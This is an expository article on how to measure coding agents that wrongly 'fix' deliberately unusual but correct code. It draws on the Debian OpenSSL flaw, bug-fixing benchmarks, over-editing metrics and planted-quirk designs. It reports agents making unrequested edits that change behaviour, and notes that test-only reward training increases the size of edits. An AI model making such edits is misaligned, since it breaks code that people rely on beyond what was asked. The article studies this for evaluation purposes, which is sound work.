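# Measuring how often coding agents wrongly "fix" deliberately unusual code

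## What a false fix is and what a test for it must contain

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run a software project's code, with little or no human steering. Software teams use agents to repair bugs and tidy old code. Some of that code looks like a mistake but is correct. A programmer wrote it that way for a reason, which may be recorded in a comment, in a contract or nowhere. An agent that "repairs" such code makes a false fix. To measure how often this happens, evaluators need a project in which they know beforehand which oddities are deliberate and which are real bugs.

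### The Debian OpenSSL flaw

People made this error long before coding agents existed. Debian is a free operating system whose maintainers package and sometimes alter other people's software. One of its packages is OpenSSL, a library that many programs use to generate cryptographic keys. A key is safe only if nobody can guess it, so OpenSSL gathers unpredictable data ("entropy") into a pool and derives its random numbers from that pool.

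In April 2006 a Debian user reported that Valgrind, a tool that checks programs for memory errors, was flagging OpenSSL's random number generator for using uninitialized memory. Using such memory is usually a bug, but according to *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008), the OpenSSL developers had deliberately mixed leftover memory contents into the generator's pool in at least three places, reasoning that extra data could do no harm. *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) reports that the Debian maintainer Kurt Roeckx traced the warnings to two lines and asked on an OpenSSL mailing list about removing both, adding that he had "no idea what effect this really has". The few people who replied did not object. One, writing from an OpenSSL address, favoured removal "if it helps with debugging". Cox took this as a go-ahead, though he later granted that it could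 have meant a temporary change for debugging only.

The two lines were identical except for a comment at the end of one. Each mixed the contents of a buffer, a stretch of memory, into the pool. According to Edge's second article, *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (2008), removing the line in the function that hands out random bytes had almost no effect on the pool, but removing the line in the function that adds entropy meant that no entropy got in. That second line was ordinary code, but some parts of OpenSSL passed unusual data to it. Only the dispensable line was marked as unusual, with a switch to turn it off and the comment "purify complains", which refers to a commercial tool similar to Valgrind. Cox suspects that these markings made the vital line look dispensable too.

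After the change, only the process ID, a number the operating system gives each running program, still varied. An affected machine could therefore generate only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size for SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote computer. The broken version entered Debian on 17 September 2006. Weimer (2008) announced the flaw on 13 May 2008 in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* and urged users to recreate all key material that the affected versions had generated.

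Cox could think of no plausible test that would have caught the fault, because each stream of numbers looked random by itself, even though two users had a good chance of getting the same stream. Doing nothing would also have been wrong, since the flood of warnings made it hard to use Valgrind on any program that relied on OpenSSL. A harmless remedy was to build OpenSSL with the existing Purify switch; another person on the mailing list had done so and seen no warnings.

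### Terms and an invented example

A repository is the collection of files that make up a software project, usually with a record of past changes. A patch is a set of changes to those files, which Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) define in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* as the lines added, removed or altered, each with the file it belongs to. A test is a short program that runs part of the code and fails if an error occurs, such as a result that differs from the expected one. A test suite is a project's collection of tests. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a common benchmark design in which evaluators check a patch with tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, and with tests that passed before and should still pass.

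An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. The code in a company's billing repository charges a fee for each day a payment is late. For any payment that arrives after the due date, it calculates the number of days as `(paid - due).days + 1`. If an invoice is due on 10 March and the customer pays on 13 March, the subtraction gives 3 and the customer is charged for 4 days. The `+ 1` looks like an off-by-one error that counts one day too many, but it is correct because the company's contract counts the due date as the first late day.

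The same repository has a scheduler that should send a reminder seven days after the due date. It computes `(today - due).days + 1` and sends the reminder when the result reaches 7. The "+ 1" is a real bug here, because it sends the reminder for the invoice above on 16 March, a day early.

The "+ 1" in the late fee is a quirk, meaning code that looks like a mistake but is deliberate and correct for its repository. The "+ 1" in the scheduler is a planted bug, a real defect that the evaluators inserted and know how to repair correctly. They form a matched pair because they look alike and only evidence elsewhere in the repository, here the contract and the reminder policy, distinguishes them. A false fix is an edit that removes or alters the behaviour that the quirk protects. Deleting the "+ 1" from the fee is a false fix because it undercharges every late customer by a day. Renaming the variable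 `paid` is not, because the fee stays the same. A miss is a planted bug that is still in place when the agent finishes.

*PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that coding agents found in whole repositories with the bugs that maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparison expressions made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. This gap suggests that agents are likely to notice a stray "+ 1". It does not show that the agents were wrong, since maintainers may overlook such bugs or put off fixing them.

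### Four outcomes

An agent working through the billing repository can change or leave each "+ 1", which gives four outcomes.

| | The agent changes it | The agent leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bug (reminder scheduler) | Bug repaired: the reminder goes out on 17 March | Bug missed: the reminder still goes out on 16 March |
| Quirk (late fee) | Quirk changed, a false fix: the customer pays for three days | Quirk kept: the customer pays for four days |

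A botched repair, which touches the scheduler but still sends the reminder on the wrong day, belongs with the misses.

A test must measure both false fixes and missed bugs, because an agent that can't tell a bug from a quirk can still score perfectly on one of them. An agent that never edits anything has a false-fix rate (the share of quirks it wrongly changed) of zero, but it misses every bug. If it instead deleted every "+ 1" it saw, it would miss no bugs but would break every quirk.

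Real agents shift between these extremes depending on how their instructions are worded. Gloaguen and colleagues gave agents reports of bugs that the code no longer contained, so the right response was to abstain, meaning to finish without changing any executable code. Given only the report, GPT-5.4 mini abstained in 60.5% of tasks. When the prompt also told it to reproduce the bug first and change nothing if the bug was absent, it abstained in 88.5%. But the same prompt raised wrongful abstentions from 77.3% to 93.6% on a different set of tasks, in which an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug and the code still needed work. A test that used only the first set of tasks would have recorded a large improvement and missed this harm.

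The same trade-off appears when models only read code and report defects. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), the defective programs had passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Pooling eight independent readings caught 30.0% of them and raised false alarms on 16.0% of correct programs. Pooling twenty readings from three model families caught 48.2%, with false alarms on 36.0%. An evaluation of false fixes therefore has to measure both missed defects and false alarms for the same agent under the same instructions.

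### The working parts

A test for false fixes has six parts: the quirks, the markers that explain them, the task with its planted bugs, the oracle, the score and the sampling. Published studies cover several of these parts, with each study covering one to three.

Each quirk must look wrong but be correct, and the evaluators must be able to prove that it is correct. Most research on needless repairs uses correct code with nothing odd about it. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) asked models to fix 1,512 correct programs. GPT-5.6 Sol left 48.0% of them untouched and broke 9.3%. Nothing in these programs was meant to invite a repair, so the results probably understate how often models would "fix" well-made quirks. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a message or file that falsely blamed their correct work for a later problem, while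 the reasons for that work stayed in the workspace. The worst of 14 models damaged the work in 60.06% of runs. This test resembles a customer's mistaken complaint about the late fee, but it doesn't show what an agent does when only the look of the code suggests a fault.

An intent marker is anything in the repository that indicates a construct is deliberate. For the late fee, it might be a comment beside the "+ 1", a test whose expected result is four days, or a copy of the contract in a documents folder. Evaluators keep the code fixed, vary the marker and see whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly. There is reason to expect that it will, because *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) found that written priority rules redirected agents more reliably than examples in the code did. Written guidance can also mislead. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested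 agents on projects that contained an outdated instruction file. The agent Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests failed after 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence to the instructions stopped the rewriting. Another agent, Claude Code, did not rewrite existing code even without that sentence.

A test needs a task that gives the agent a reason to edit, and planted bugs for it to find. *RepoClean* (2026) asks agents to remove obsolete code while keeping the code that a project still needs, and its case analysis shows them misjudging what to keep and what to remove. In the 250 tasks of *CWE-bench* (2026), agents have to find and repair security flaws that the evaluators injected into real repositories, without being given a diagnosis. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) likewise inserts faults into working code, so the smallest correct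 repair is to reverse the insertion. Knowing that repair lets evaluators recognise over-editing, which means changing more code than a correct repair needs. The wording of the request also matters. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often rejected correct code when a prompt asked them to judge it, justify the verdict and propose a fix.

The oracle is the procedure that decides, from the agent's output, whether a quirk survived or a bug was repaired. Comparing the text before and after is too crude, because an agent could rewrite the late-fee line as `(paid - due + timedelta(days=1)).days`, which looks different but yields the same four days. In Zhan and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol altered 52% of the correct programs and made the tests fail on 9.3%. Yet the tests that come with a task can miss damage. For *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel,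 Steenhoek and Hu (2026) took agents' patches that had passed such tests, undid each block of changed code separately and reran the tests. On average, 11% of the code blocks in a patch could be undone without making the tests fail. Of the blocks in this group that they probed with further inputs, 89% changed what the program did. A quirk therefore needs its own check of the behaviour it protects. For the late fee, that check could run the calculation on the March invoice and confirm that it returns four days.

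The score must combine the two kinds of error while separating an agent's skill at distinguishing bugs and quirks from its general readiness to edit. The sample must include enough quirks, repositories and repeated runs for evaluators to trust a difference between two agents or two kinds of marker. With 200 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals around Gloaguen and colleagues' abstention rates extended up to about seven percentage points on either side. Dividing 200 quirks among several kinds of marker would widen the interval for each kind, because each group would be smaller.

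Literature searches up to early December 2026 found no benchmark that combines all six parts. Even related problems have mostly been studied separately. Of the eight earlier studies that Zhan and colleagues tabulate, six examine over-editing, one examines repairs to nonexistent bugs, and none examines both. *PreciseCoder* measures both, but on programs without deliberately unusual code. For now, any figure for how often today's agents make false fixes has to be extrapolated from experiments on more ordinary code.

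## Why standard bug-fixing benchmarks do not record false fixes

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned real bug reports into tasks for language models, and many later benchmarks follow the same format. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists versions that cover other programming languages, bug reports with images, and longer tasks. An agent does well on these benchmarks by making a change that the evaluators know is needed. Its other changes affect its score only if one of the benchmark's tests detects them.

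### Building and scoring a SWE-bench task

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where developers keep repositories. Users report bugs or request features there by opening an issue. A developer who wants to resolve the issue submits a patch, known as a pull request, and the maintainers merge it if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues turned merged pull requests into tasks as follows:

1. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed at least one test file.
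2. They restored the repository to its state just before the pull request. The agent receives this code and the text of the issue.
3. They separated the pull request's changes to tests from its other changes, which serve as the reference repair. The agent sees neither.
4. They added the new tests and ran every test in the files that the pull request had changed, once without the reference repair and once with it. Tests that fail without the repair and pass with it are "fail-to-pass". Tests that pass both times are "pass-to-pass". They discarded any task that had no fail-to-pass test.
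5. When an agent has finished, the evaluators apply its patch and run these tests again. The agent has resolved the task only if all of them pass.

SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks drawn from 93,139 pull requests in 12 Python projects. An agent's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. According to *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), the same measure is used in a later Java benchmark and in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people selected for clear wording and reliable tests.

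Step 4 ensures that at least one test fails on the untouched code, so an agent that changes nothing scores zero on every task. Such a benchmark would exclude the already repaired bugs that Gloaguen and colleagues used, because no test would go from failing to passing.

Only the pass-to-pass tests protect code the agent should leave alone, and they are few relative to the size of the codebase. The median task has 51 tests that check existing behaviour, while the average repository has 438,000 lines of non-test code. These tests also come from the files the original developer edited, so they tend to cover the same feature as the bug. On the SWE-bench website, the developers describe the fail-to-pass tests as the "primary signal for evaluation".

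### The late fee in a SWE-bench task

Suppose a customer of the billing company complains that payment reminders arrive a day early. A maintainer deletes the "+ 1" from the scheduler and adds a test to `test_reminders.py`. The test checks that the reminder for the invoice due on 10 March goes out on 17 March. It fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, so it becomes the fail-to-pass test. The other tests in `test_reminders.py` become pass-to-pass tests. The scorer never runs the late-fee tests in `test_fees.py`, because the maintainer had no reason to edit that file.

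| What the agent does | Reminder | Late fee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the scheduler's "+ 1" | Right day | Correct | Resolved |
| Deletes both | Right day | A day too little | Resolved |
| Deletes the late fee's "+ 1" | A day early | A day too little | Not resolved |
| Changes nothing | A day early | Correct | Not resolved |

An agent that deletes both gets a full score, even though every late customer now pays too little. If an agent only breaks the fee, it scores zero, the same as an agent that changes nothing.

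Running the whole test suite would help in some repositories. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that ignoring test files that a pull request had not changed notably inflated scores, and suggested running all of the developers' tests by default. In the billing repository, `test_fees.py` would then run, but it would expose the false fix only if one of its tests makes a late payment and checks the exact fee. A test that checks that an on-time payment has no fee would still pass.

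If a test does specify the fee at four days, the agent can read it in the repository from the start, so the test is an intent marker as well as a check. A benchmark that relied on existing tests would therefore catch false fixes mainly where the agent had clear evidence that the code was deliberate. It would miss them where the only evidence was a contract in a documents folder, and agents are probably more likely to make false fixes there.

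### What existing tests leave unchecked

*Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) examines the tests of two benchmarks in which a model edits code according to a written instruction. CanItEdit has 105 Python problems that programmers wrote for the benchmark, with a median of 13 tests per problem. These tests run nearly every line of the solution. EDIT-Bench has 108 problems drawn from developers' everyday requests to a coding assistant. Its median is four tests per problem, and 14 problems have only one. In the typical problem, the tests run only 40% of the statements in the file.

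In 39 EDIT-Bench problems, the tests ran less than 75% of the edited lines. With a language model's help, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur judged that 59% of these weaker test suites would not detect changes outside the part the user had asked to edit. In one problem, the user asks for dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the dropout layers in the network. A model could add those layers, change the sizes of the convolution filters, and still pass.

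CanItEdit's test coverage is much better, but coverage only shows that a line ran. A test could run the late-fee calculation and check only that the fee is above zero.

Tests do sometimes catch an unrequested change. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, describe a case from SWE-bench Verified involving astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The issue asked for a new option, `header_rows`, for writing tables in RST, a plain-text format. Working alone, the agent Claude Code wrote a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. Qiu and Gill also ran it with a reviewer agent and a critic agent that checks the reviewer's comments. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately, and the critic did not reject the question as irrelevant. The main agent then added a `read()` method and removed the setting `start_line=3` from an existing class, and the resulting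 32-line patch failed the hidden tests.

Qiu and Gill judged both changes unnecessary, but they do not report which one made the tests fail. The setting also belonged to the feature the issue was about, where the hidden tests were most likely to detect a change. They are less likely to detect a change to the late fee, because the reported bug is in the reminders. The overall scores would not have revealed the problem either, because adding the two helpers raised the success rate across all 500 tasks from 71.6% to 75.2%.

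### Measuring the size of an edit

Evaluators can also look for unrequested changes by comparing a model's patch with the smallest correct one. *When Models Edit Too Much* did this with 400 functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems with reference solutions and tests. The researchers planted one or two faults in each solution, such as `<` in place of `<=` or an off-by-one index, and kept the function only if its tests then failed. The functions average about ten lines. Half of the correct repairs change a single token, such as a name, number or operator, and none affects more than two lines.

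The researchers measured over-editing as excess edit distance. Let C be the faulty function, G the correct repair and M the model's repair. The distance d between two versions is the smallest number of tokens that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. Comments and formatting do not count. The excess is then:

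E(M) = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose a function has 100 tokens and the correct repair replaces one of them, so d(G, C) is 0.01. If a model replaces that token and 20 others, d(M, C) is 0.21 and the excess is 0.20. The researchers calculated the excess only for repairs that passed the tests.

One of the functions had an off-by-one bug that a one-line change fixes. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, type conversions, handling of missing values and resampling of a curve. Both the one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version pass the same five tests. The researchers gave this function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose five attempts all passed, the median number of inserted lines per model ranged from 2 to 60.

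Across 50 model settings, the average excess was 0.195 when the prompt ended with "Fix and complete my function." When the researchers added "but keep as much of the original code as possible", it fell to 0.131. The share of functions that the models repaired rose slightly, from 81.5% to 83.7%, so the larger edits had not helped them pass the tests. The effect varied by model, as these four reasoning models show:

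| Model | Excess, plain request | Excess, request to preserve code | Repaired, plain request | Repaired, request to preserve code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 0.08 | 85.8% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 91.2% | 93.0% |

To check the measure, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority preferred one repair, it had the lower excess in 94.8% of cases for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness to the original. A reviewer separately checked 100 repairs with a high excess, found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative repairs, and could not decide on four. A high excess is therefore good evidence of over-editing, though not proof in any single case.

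The excess score is poor evidence of a false fix because a harmful edit can be tiny. Suppose a single 100-token function contained both the late fee and the reminder scheduler. An agent that repaired the scheduler but also deleted the fee's "+ 1" would have removed two extra tokens, an excess of 0.02. That is well below the average for Claude Opus 4.7, which is the lowest in the table. A long rewrite that left every fee unchanged would score far worse.

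Some of the large edits changed behaviour. The researchers had GPT-5.5 classify all 530 repairs by five models that passed the tests and had an excess of 0.5 or more. It labelled 34.7% as "contract drift", meaning that the repair changed the function's outputs, its side effects or the way it modifies data. In one case, a function was supposed to write each measurement of processor use on its own line, but GPT-5.5's repair wrote them all as a single list. The tests passed, but a program that read the file line by line might have stopped working. The 34.7% figure is rough because five models that labelled a sample of repairs agreed only moderately on this category.

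*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) counts edited lines instead of tokens and scores each planted bug separately. Its main set consists of 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs each, and the prompt tells the model to make minimal edits. To decide whether a model has fixed a particular bug, the evaluators take the correct program, swap in the model's own edits for that bug, and run the tests. They then calculate two scores:

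edit-level precision = lines in the reference repairs of the fixed bugs ÷ all lines that the model edited

bug-level recall = fixed bugs ÷ planted bugs

The published precision scores are slightly more lenient. On the main set, they include credit for up to two extra lines per bug if the model's repair does not work without them.

These scores separate models with similar test results. GPT-5.1-Codex produced programs that passed all tests in 76.1% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 75.7%, but their precision was 39.7% and 71.8%. On a second set, with larger bugs and some files from real repositories, GPT-5.5 passed more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (84.3% against 75.8%) but had lower precision (60.9% against 77.8%). Claude Code could run the tests and read the error messages, but its precision was still only about 50% on a sample from the main set.

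A false fix in the billing repository would lower an agent's precision, but so would a harmless unnecessary edit. An agent that deletes both "+ 1"s has edited two lines where one was needed, so its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%. An agent that repairs the scheduler and rewords another line without changing what it does gets the same scores. Distinguishing the two agents would require a separate check of the late fee.

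Scoring by tests alone can also encourage over-editing if developers use the score to train models. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, with a reward that depended only on whether its repairs worked. On Python, its success rate rose from 86.3% to 89.8%, but the share of attempts that worked and changed no more than the reference repair fell from 60.7% to 47.4%. On Verilog, a language for designing circuits, success rose from 57.4% to 68.4% while that share fell from 36.7% to 8.5%. When they instead used a reward that penalised larger edits, the model was slightly more successful in both languages, and the share rose to 81.6% on Python and 68.1% on Verilog. They measured only the size of edits, so the effect on deliberately unusual code is unknown, but a model that rewrites more code has more chances to alter something deliberate.

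### Why an unmatched bug report is not a false alarm

In all of these benchmarks, the model is told that the code needs a change. An agent that tidies a repository has to decide for itself what is wrong, and bug-finding benchmarks are closer to this. *PROBE* uses snapshots of 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories from 1 January 2025. Its reference set is the 2,457 bugs that were already in those snapshots and that maintainers fixed by 1 July 2026.

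The agents search the January 2025 code and report what they find without editing anything. The researchers split the work into 740 sessions, each covering a small group of files, because agents that audited a whole repository in one session reported very little. A language model then judges whether a finding has the same cause as a reference bug. Recall is the share of reference bugs that the agent found, and precision is the share of its findings that match a reference bug.

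With this procedure, the best run found 20.8% of the reference bugs, and at most 8.1% of any run's findings matched a reference bug. Most of the unmatched findings were probably real bugs, though. The researchers had a panel of language models check a sample of findings, with instructions to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input. The panel judged about 85% of them valid, including 84% of those that matched no reference bug. One of the researchers graded 180 of these findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 that both could decide.

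Precision is so low partly because the reference set contains only bugs that somebody fixed within 18 months. The researchers estimate from the pace of repairs that maintainers would fix 5,200 to 5,900 of the bugs in the January 2025 code within five years, and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten. An agent that reported exactly those bugs would still match only the 2,457 in the reference set, so its precision would be between 26% (2,457 out of 9,400) and 47% (2,457 out of 5,200).

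An unmatched finding can therefore be a real bug that nobody has fixed yet, a misreading of the code, or a quirk the agent mistook for a bug. Suppose an agent reports 100 bugs and seven match the reference set. If 84% of the other 93 are valid, about 78 are real bugs and 15 are not. Some of those 15 may be quirks, but *PROBE* does not record how many.

A panel of judges can't reliably identify the quirks, because it can make the same mistake as the agent. A judge that ran the late-fee calculation on the March invoice would see a four-day charge on a payment that was three days late, which would look like a demonstrated bug. To reject the finding, the judge would have to look up the contract and apply it, which the agent failed to do.

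Maintainers' fixes are not always reliable either. The *PROBE* researchers checked 100 of their reference bugs by hand and rejected 12. A reference set built in 2007 from Debian's history might well have listed the removal of the two OpenSSL lines as a bug fix, because the change stopped the Valgrind warnings and nobody had yet announced the flaw it caused.

Evaluators who plant the quirks themselves avoid these problems. They write the "+ 1" and the contract that requires it, so they know before the agent starts that any edit changing the fee is wrong. They also don't need a complete list of the repository's other bugs, because the false-fix rate is the share of planted quirks that the agent wrongly "fixes". Repairing a real but unknown bug doesn't change that rate.

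## Building quirks that look wrong and are right

A planted quirk must look wrong enough that a competent programmer would want to fix it, but it must also be correct beyond reasonable dispute. These requirements conflict because the more wrong a line looks, the harder it is to show that nobody should change it.

### Four kinds of quirk

Some quirks have an odd form but ordinary behaviour. Suppose the billing program prints invoices in batches of 50 and counts the batches like this:

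```python
batches = -(-invoices // 50)
```

The expression `-(-invoices // 50)` calculates how many batches of 50 are needed to print every invoice. The two minus signs look like a mistake, but Python's `//` rounds down, so negating the number before and after the division rounds the result up. For 120 invoices, this gives three batches. If an agent deletes both signs, it gets two batches, and the last 20 invoices never print. Rewriting the line as `math.ceil(invoices / 50)` is harmless because the code only needs the rounded-up result.

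Researchers have catalogued many such patterns as "atoms of confusion", small constructs that programmers tend to misread and that have a clearer equivalent. In C++, for example, `013` means 11 because the leading zero marks it as octal (base 8). In *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?*, van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor (2026) asked ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot to remove such patterns from C++ code, and both removed most kinds reliably. Removing a pattern is not a false fix if the code still behaves the same, but a model that misreads the code may change its behaviour. ChatGPT correctly predicted the output of all five programs with numbers in ordinary notation, but only two of five when the notation was unusual, because it read octal numbers as decimal.

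In other quirks the behaviour itself is unusual, and a contract or an old client requires it. The late fee belongs here, and so does this misspelt field:

```python
return {"invoice": inv.id, "recieved": inv.paid_on}
```

Suppose a customer's accounting software has looked for the payment date under "recieved" for years. If an agent corrects the spelling, the software no longer finds the date. *ICAE-Bench* (2026), in which agents build software from a specification, hides up to three requirements per task and chooses the least guessable ones. Its examples are deliberate typos, obscure constants and unusual sentinel values (special values with an agreed meaning, such as "no data"). These also make good quirks because an agent can't guess them from general programming knowledge and has to look in the repository.

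A quirk can also protect a property that ordinary tests do not see. This function checks a secret token that a customer's software sends with each request:

```python
def same_token(a, b):
    diff = len(a) ^ len(b)
    for x, y in zip(a, b):
        diff |= x ^ y
    return diff == 0
```

The loop continues after it finds a difference, which looks wasteful. Replacing the body with `return a == b` gives the same answer for every pair of tokens. But `==` may stop at the first difference, so an attacker who times many attempts could learn how much of a guess is right. Code whose running time does not depend on secret data is called constant-time code. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) describes a related technique that adds dead code so that both branches of a decision take equally long. An agent told to tidy up has good reason to delete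 that dead code. A deliberate delay can also look wasteful. If a bank accepts only two payments a second, the program may pause for half a second after each one, and tests with a simulated bank will pass faster without the pause.

Evaluators have to confirm that such a property holds. According to *Breaking Bad* (2024), compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, often undo constant-time code, for example by adding an early exit to a loop. If the compiler has already done this, the quirk protects nothing, so changing it does no harm.

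Finally, a file may be broken on purpose. The billing program has to reject files that arrive incomplete, so its test data include `truncated.json`:

```text
{"invoice": 1041, "amount": 250.00
```

If an agent adds the missing closing brace, the input file is no longer invalid. A test that expects an error will then fail, and the agent may change the test too. A test that only checks that the program doesn't crash will still pass, but it will no longer cover incomplete files.

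### From a site to a finished quirk

Evaluators can build a quirk in six steps:

1. Choose a site that the agent will probably read during its task, such as the fee calculation near the reminder scheduler.
2. Write the quirk in the project's own style.
3. Write the requirement that makes it correct. "The due date counts as the first late day" settles the fee. "Late fees begin promptly" does not.
4. Add a dependent, meaning something else that breaks if the quirk changes. For the late fee, this could be a monthly comparison with the customer's own records, which show four days.
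5. Ask reviewers who don't know which items are quirks and which are bugs to rate how suspicious each one looks.
6. Discard the items that nobody would want to fix.

Evaluators can adapt quirks from tools that create bugs. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 small edits that turn correct programs into faulty ones, including one that inserts a "+ 1". The same edit produces a quirk if the evaluators also write a requirement that calls for it. Arithmetic and comparisons are promising places for quirks, since the agents in *PROBE* reported faults there more often than maintainers fixed them. The agents also over-reported missing checks for extreme inputs, such as an empty list, so they should be prone to adding a check that the programmer left out on purpose.

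Evaluators can prove that a quirk is correct by pointing to something that depends on it. If that dependent is in the repository, it is also an intent marker, so evaluators who want to study code without markers need to keep the dependent private.

No published benchmark plants quirks like these and counts how often agents change them. The nearest precedent is RedHerring, a defence against attackers who use agents to search software for security holes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, planted decoys in 33 open-source projects. Each decoy imitates a real vulnerability, but its dangerous operation sits behind a condition that no input can meet. The defenders have several kinds of condition and pick one that suits the surrounding code. In one kind, the operation runs only if an input x satisfies

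x² ≡ A (mod N),

meaning that x² and A leave the same remainder when divided by N. The defenders choose A so that no x works. With N = 21 and A = 5, for example, squares leave the remainders 0, 1, 4, 7, 9, 15, 16 and 18, but never 5. Here N is the product of 3 and 7. With two very large primes instead, defenders who know the primes can still prove quickly that the decoy is safe, while an agent that knows only N and A faces a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard.

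A quirk should not be hard to check in this way. The agent must be able to discover that the code is right, or a false fix would reflect bad luck rather than bad judgement. Two other features of RedHerring are worth copying. Zhang and colleagues rewrote each decoy with the host project's types, data structures and naming conventions, and they verified that the project's tested behaviour had not changed. They measured how many real vulnerabilities agents found with a fixed budget, and that number fell by 38.7% to 60.4%, depending on the model. They did not study whether agents would edit the decoys.

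The blind ratings are necessary because authors misjudge how odd their own code looks. In *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (Langhout and Aniche, 2021), 132 computer science students compared code with and without 14 supposedly confusing patterns. They found the odd version more confusing or less readable for only 10 of the 14. Reviewers should also say whether they would change a line, as well as whether it looks strange. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites a survey in which most programmers recognised certain patterns as confusing but were often reluctant to rewrite working code.

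Quirks that look unremarkable lower the measured false-fix rate, because agents have little reason to change them. Suppose 40 of 100 quirks look unremarkable, and an agent changes 15 of the other 60 and none of these 40. Its false-fix rate is 15% if the evaluators keep the unremarkable quirks and 25% if they discard them.

Code that looks wrong to people may not look wrong to an agent, though. In van de Wetering and colleagues' small test, unclear operator precedence, which is known to confuse people, did not make models worse at predicting a program's output. Evaluators could add language models to the panel, but not the ones they plan to test, because that would select the items those models are most likely to flag as wrong and so inflate the models' false-fix rates.

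### Planting and validating edits in SWE-Touch

*SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) plants code that looks reasonable but is wrong, the reverse of a quirk. While an agent repairs a bug, a simulated user edits nearby code in a way that conflicts with the repair, then asks the agent to keep the edit. The agent should override the user's change. Evaluators of false fixes want the agent to leave the planted code alone, but they can choose, write and validate their edits in much the same way.

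The researchers used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. To find sites where agents were likely to encounter a quirk, they ran three models on each task and looked for lines that the models had edited in common. This worked for 174 tasks. For another 24, they used lines that the models had read, and for the last two, they used the location of the reference repair.

A separate agent running GPT-5.5 then wrote the edits. Each edit had to reflect a plausible mistaken belief about the code, such as an overly narrow assumption. The agent was not allowed to alter tests, introduce syntax errors or simply corrupt the reference repair. The edits averaged seven changed lines.

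To validate an edit, the researchers ran the tests that fail because of the original bug. These tests had to pass with the reference repair alone, fail with the planted edit alone, and fail with both together. The last condition means an agent can't succeed by making the standard repair and ignoring the edit. The researchers obtained usable edits for 192 tasks, of which 150 met all three conditions. For the other 42, the reference repair no longer fitted the edited code, so they could not test the combination. They kept these edits anyway, because the agents never see the reference repair.

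A quirk and a planted bug need a similar set of trials, with a separate check for each:

| State of the repository | Check on the quirk | Check on the bug |
|---|---|---|
| As planted | Passes | Fails |
| After the tempting change to the quirk | Fails | Fails |
| After the reference repair of the bug | Passes | Passes |

The last row guards against cases where fixing the bug would break the quirk. If the late fee and the reminder scheduler both called a shared function that adds the "+ 1", deleting it there would repair the reminder but break the fee. The evaluators would then have to make sure the reminder could be repaired separately, or discard the item.

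A planted edit misled GLM 5.1 in one SWE-Touch task. Django, a Python framework for building websites, was saving a renamed record to the wrong database, and the right repair was to tell the save command which database to use. The planted edit made the function stop early for every database except the default one, with a comment that a later step would handle the others. GLM 5.1 made the right repair but kept the early stop, and failed the task.

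Across nine models, the planted conflicting edits lowered the share of solved tasks by an average of 7.7 percentage points, ranging from 1.3 points for GPT-5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. The interruption itself did not cause the loss. When the simulated user made a small helpful edit instead, the average for seven of the models fell by only 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 for the same seven under the conflicting edits. The conflicting edits also lowered the success of all four models tested without the user's message.

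When agents failed, they often left the conflicting code in place. GPT-5.5 classified 526 failed runs on tasks the agents had solved without the edit, and in 63.3% of them the conflicting behaviour was still active at the end. In a sample of 90 runs, about half of them successes, agents removed or worked against the user's last edit in 64 (71.1%).

These results suggest that an agent could achieve a low false-fix rate simply by deferring to existing code.

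### Matched pairs

A matched pair of a quirk and a bug reveals when an agent always defers to existing code. The agent should keep the quirk and fix the bug, so treating both the same way gets one of them wrong.

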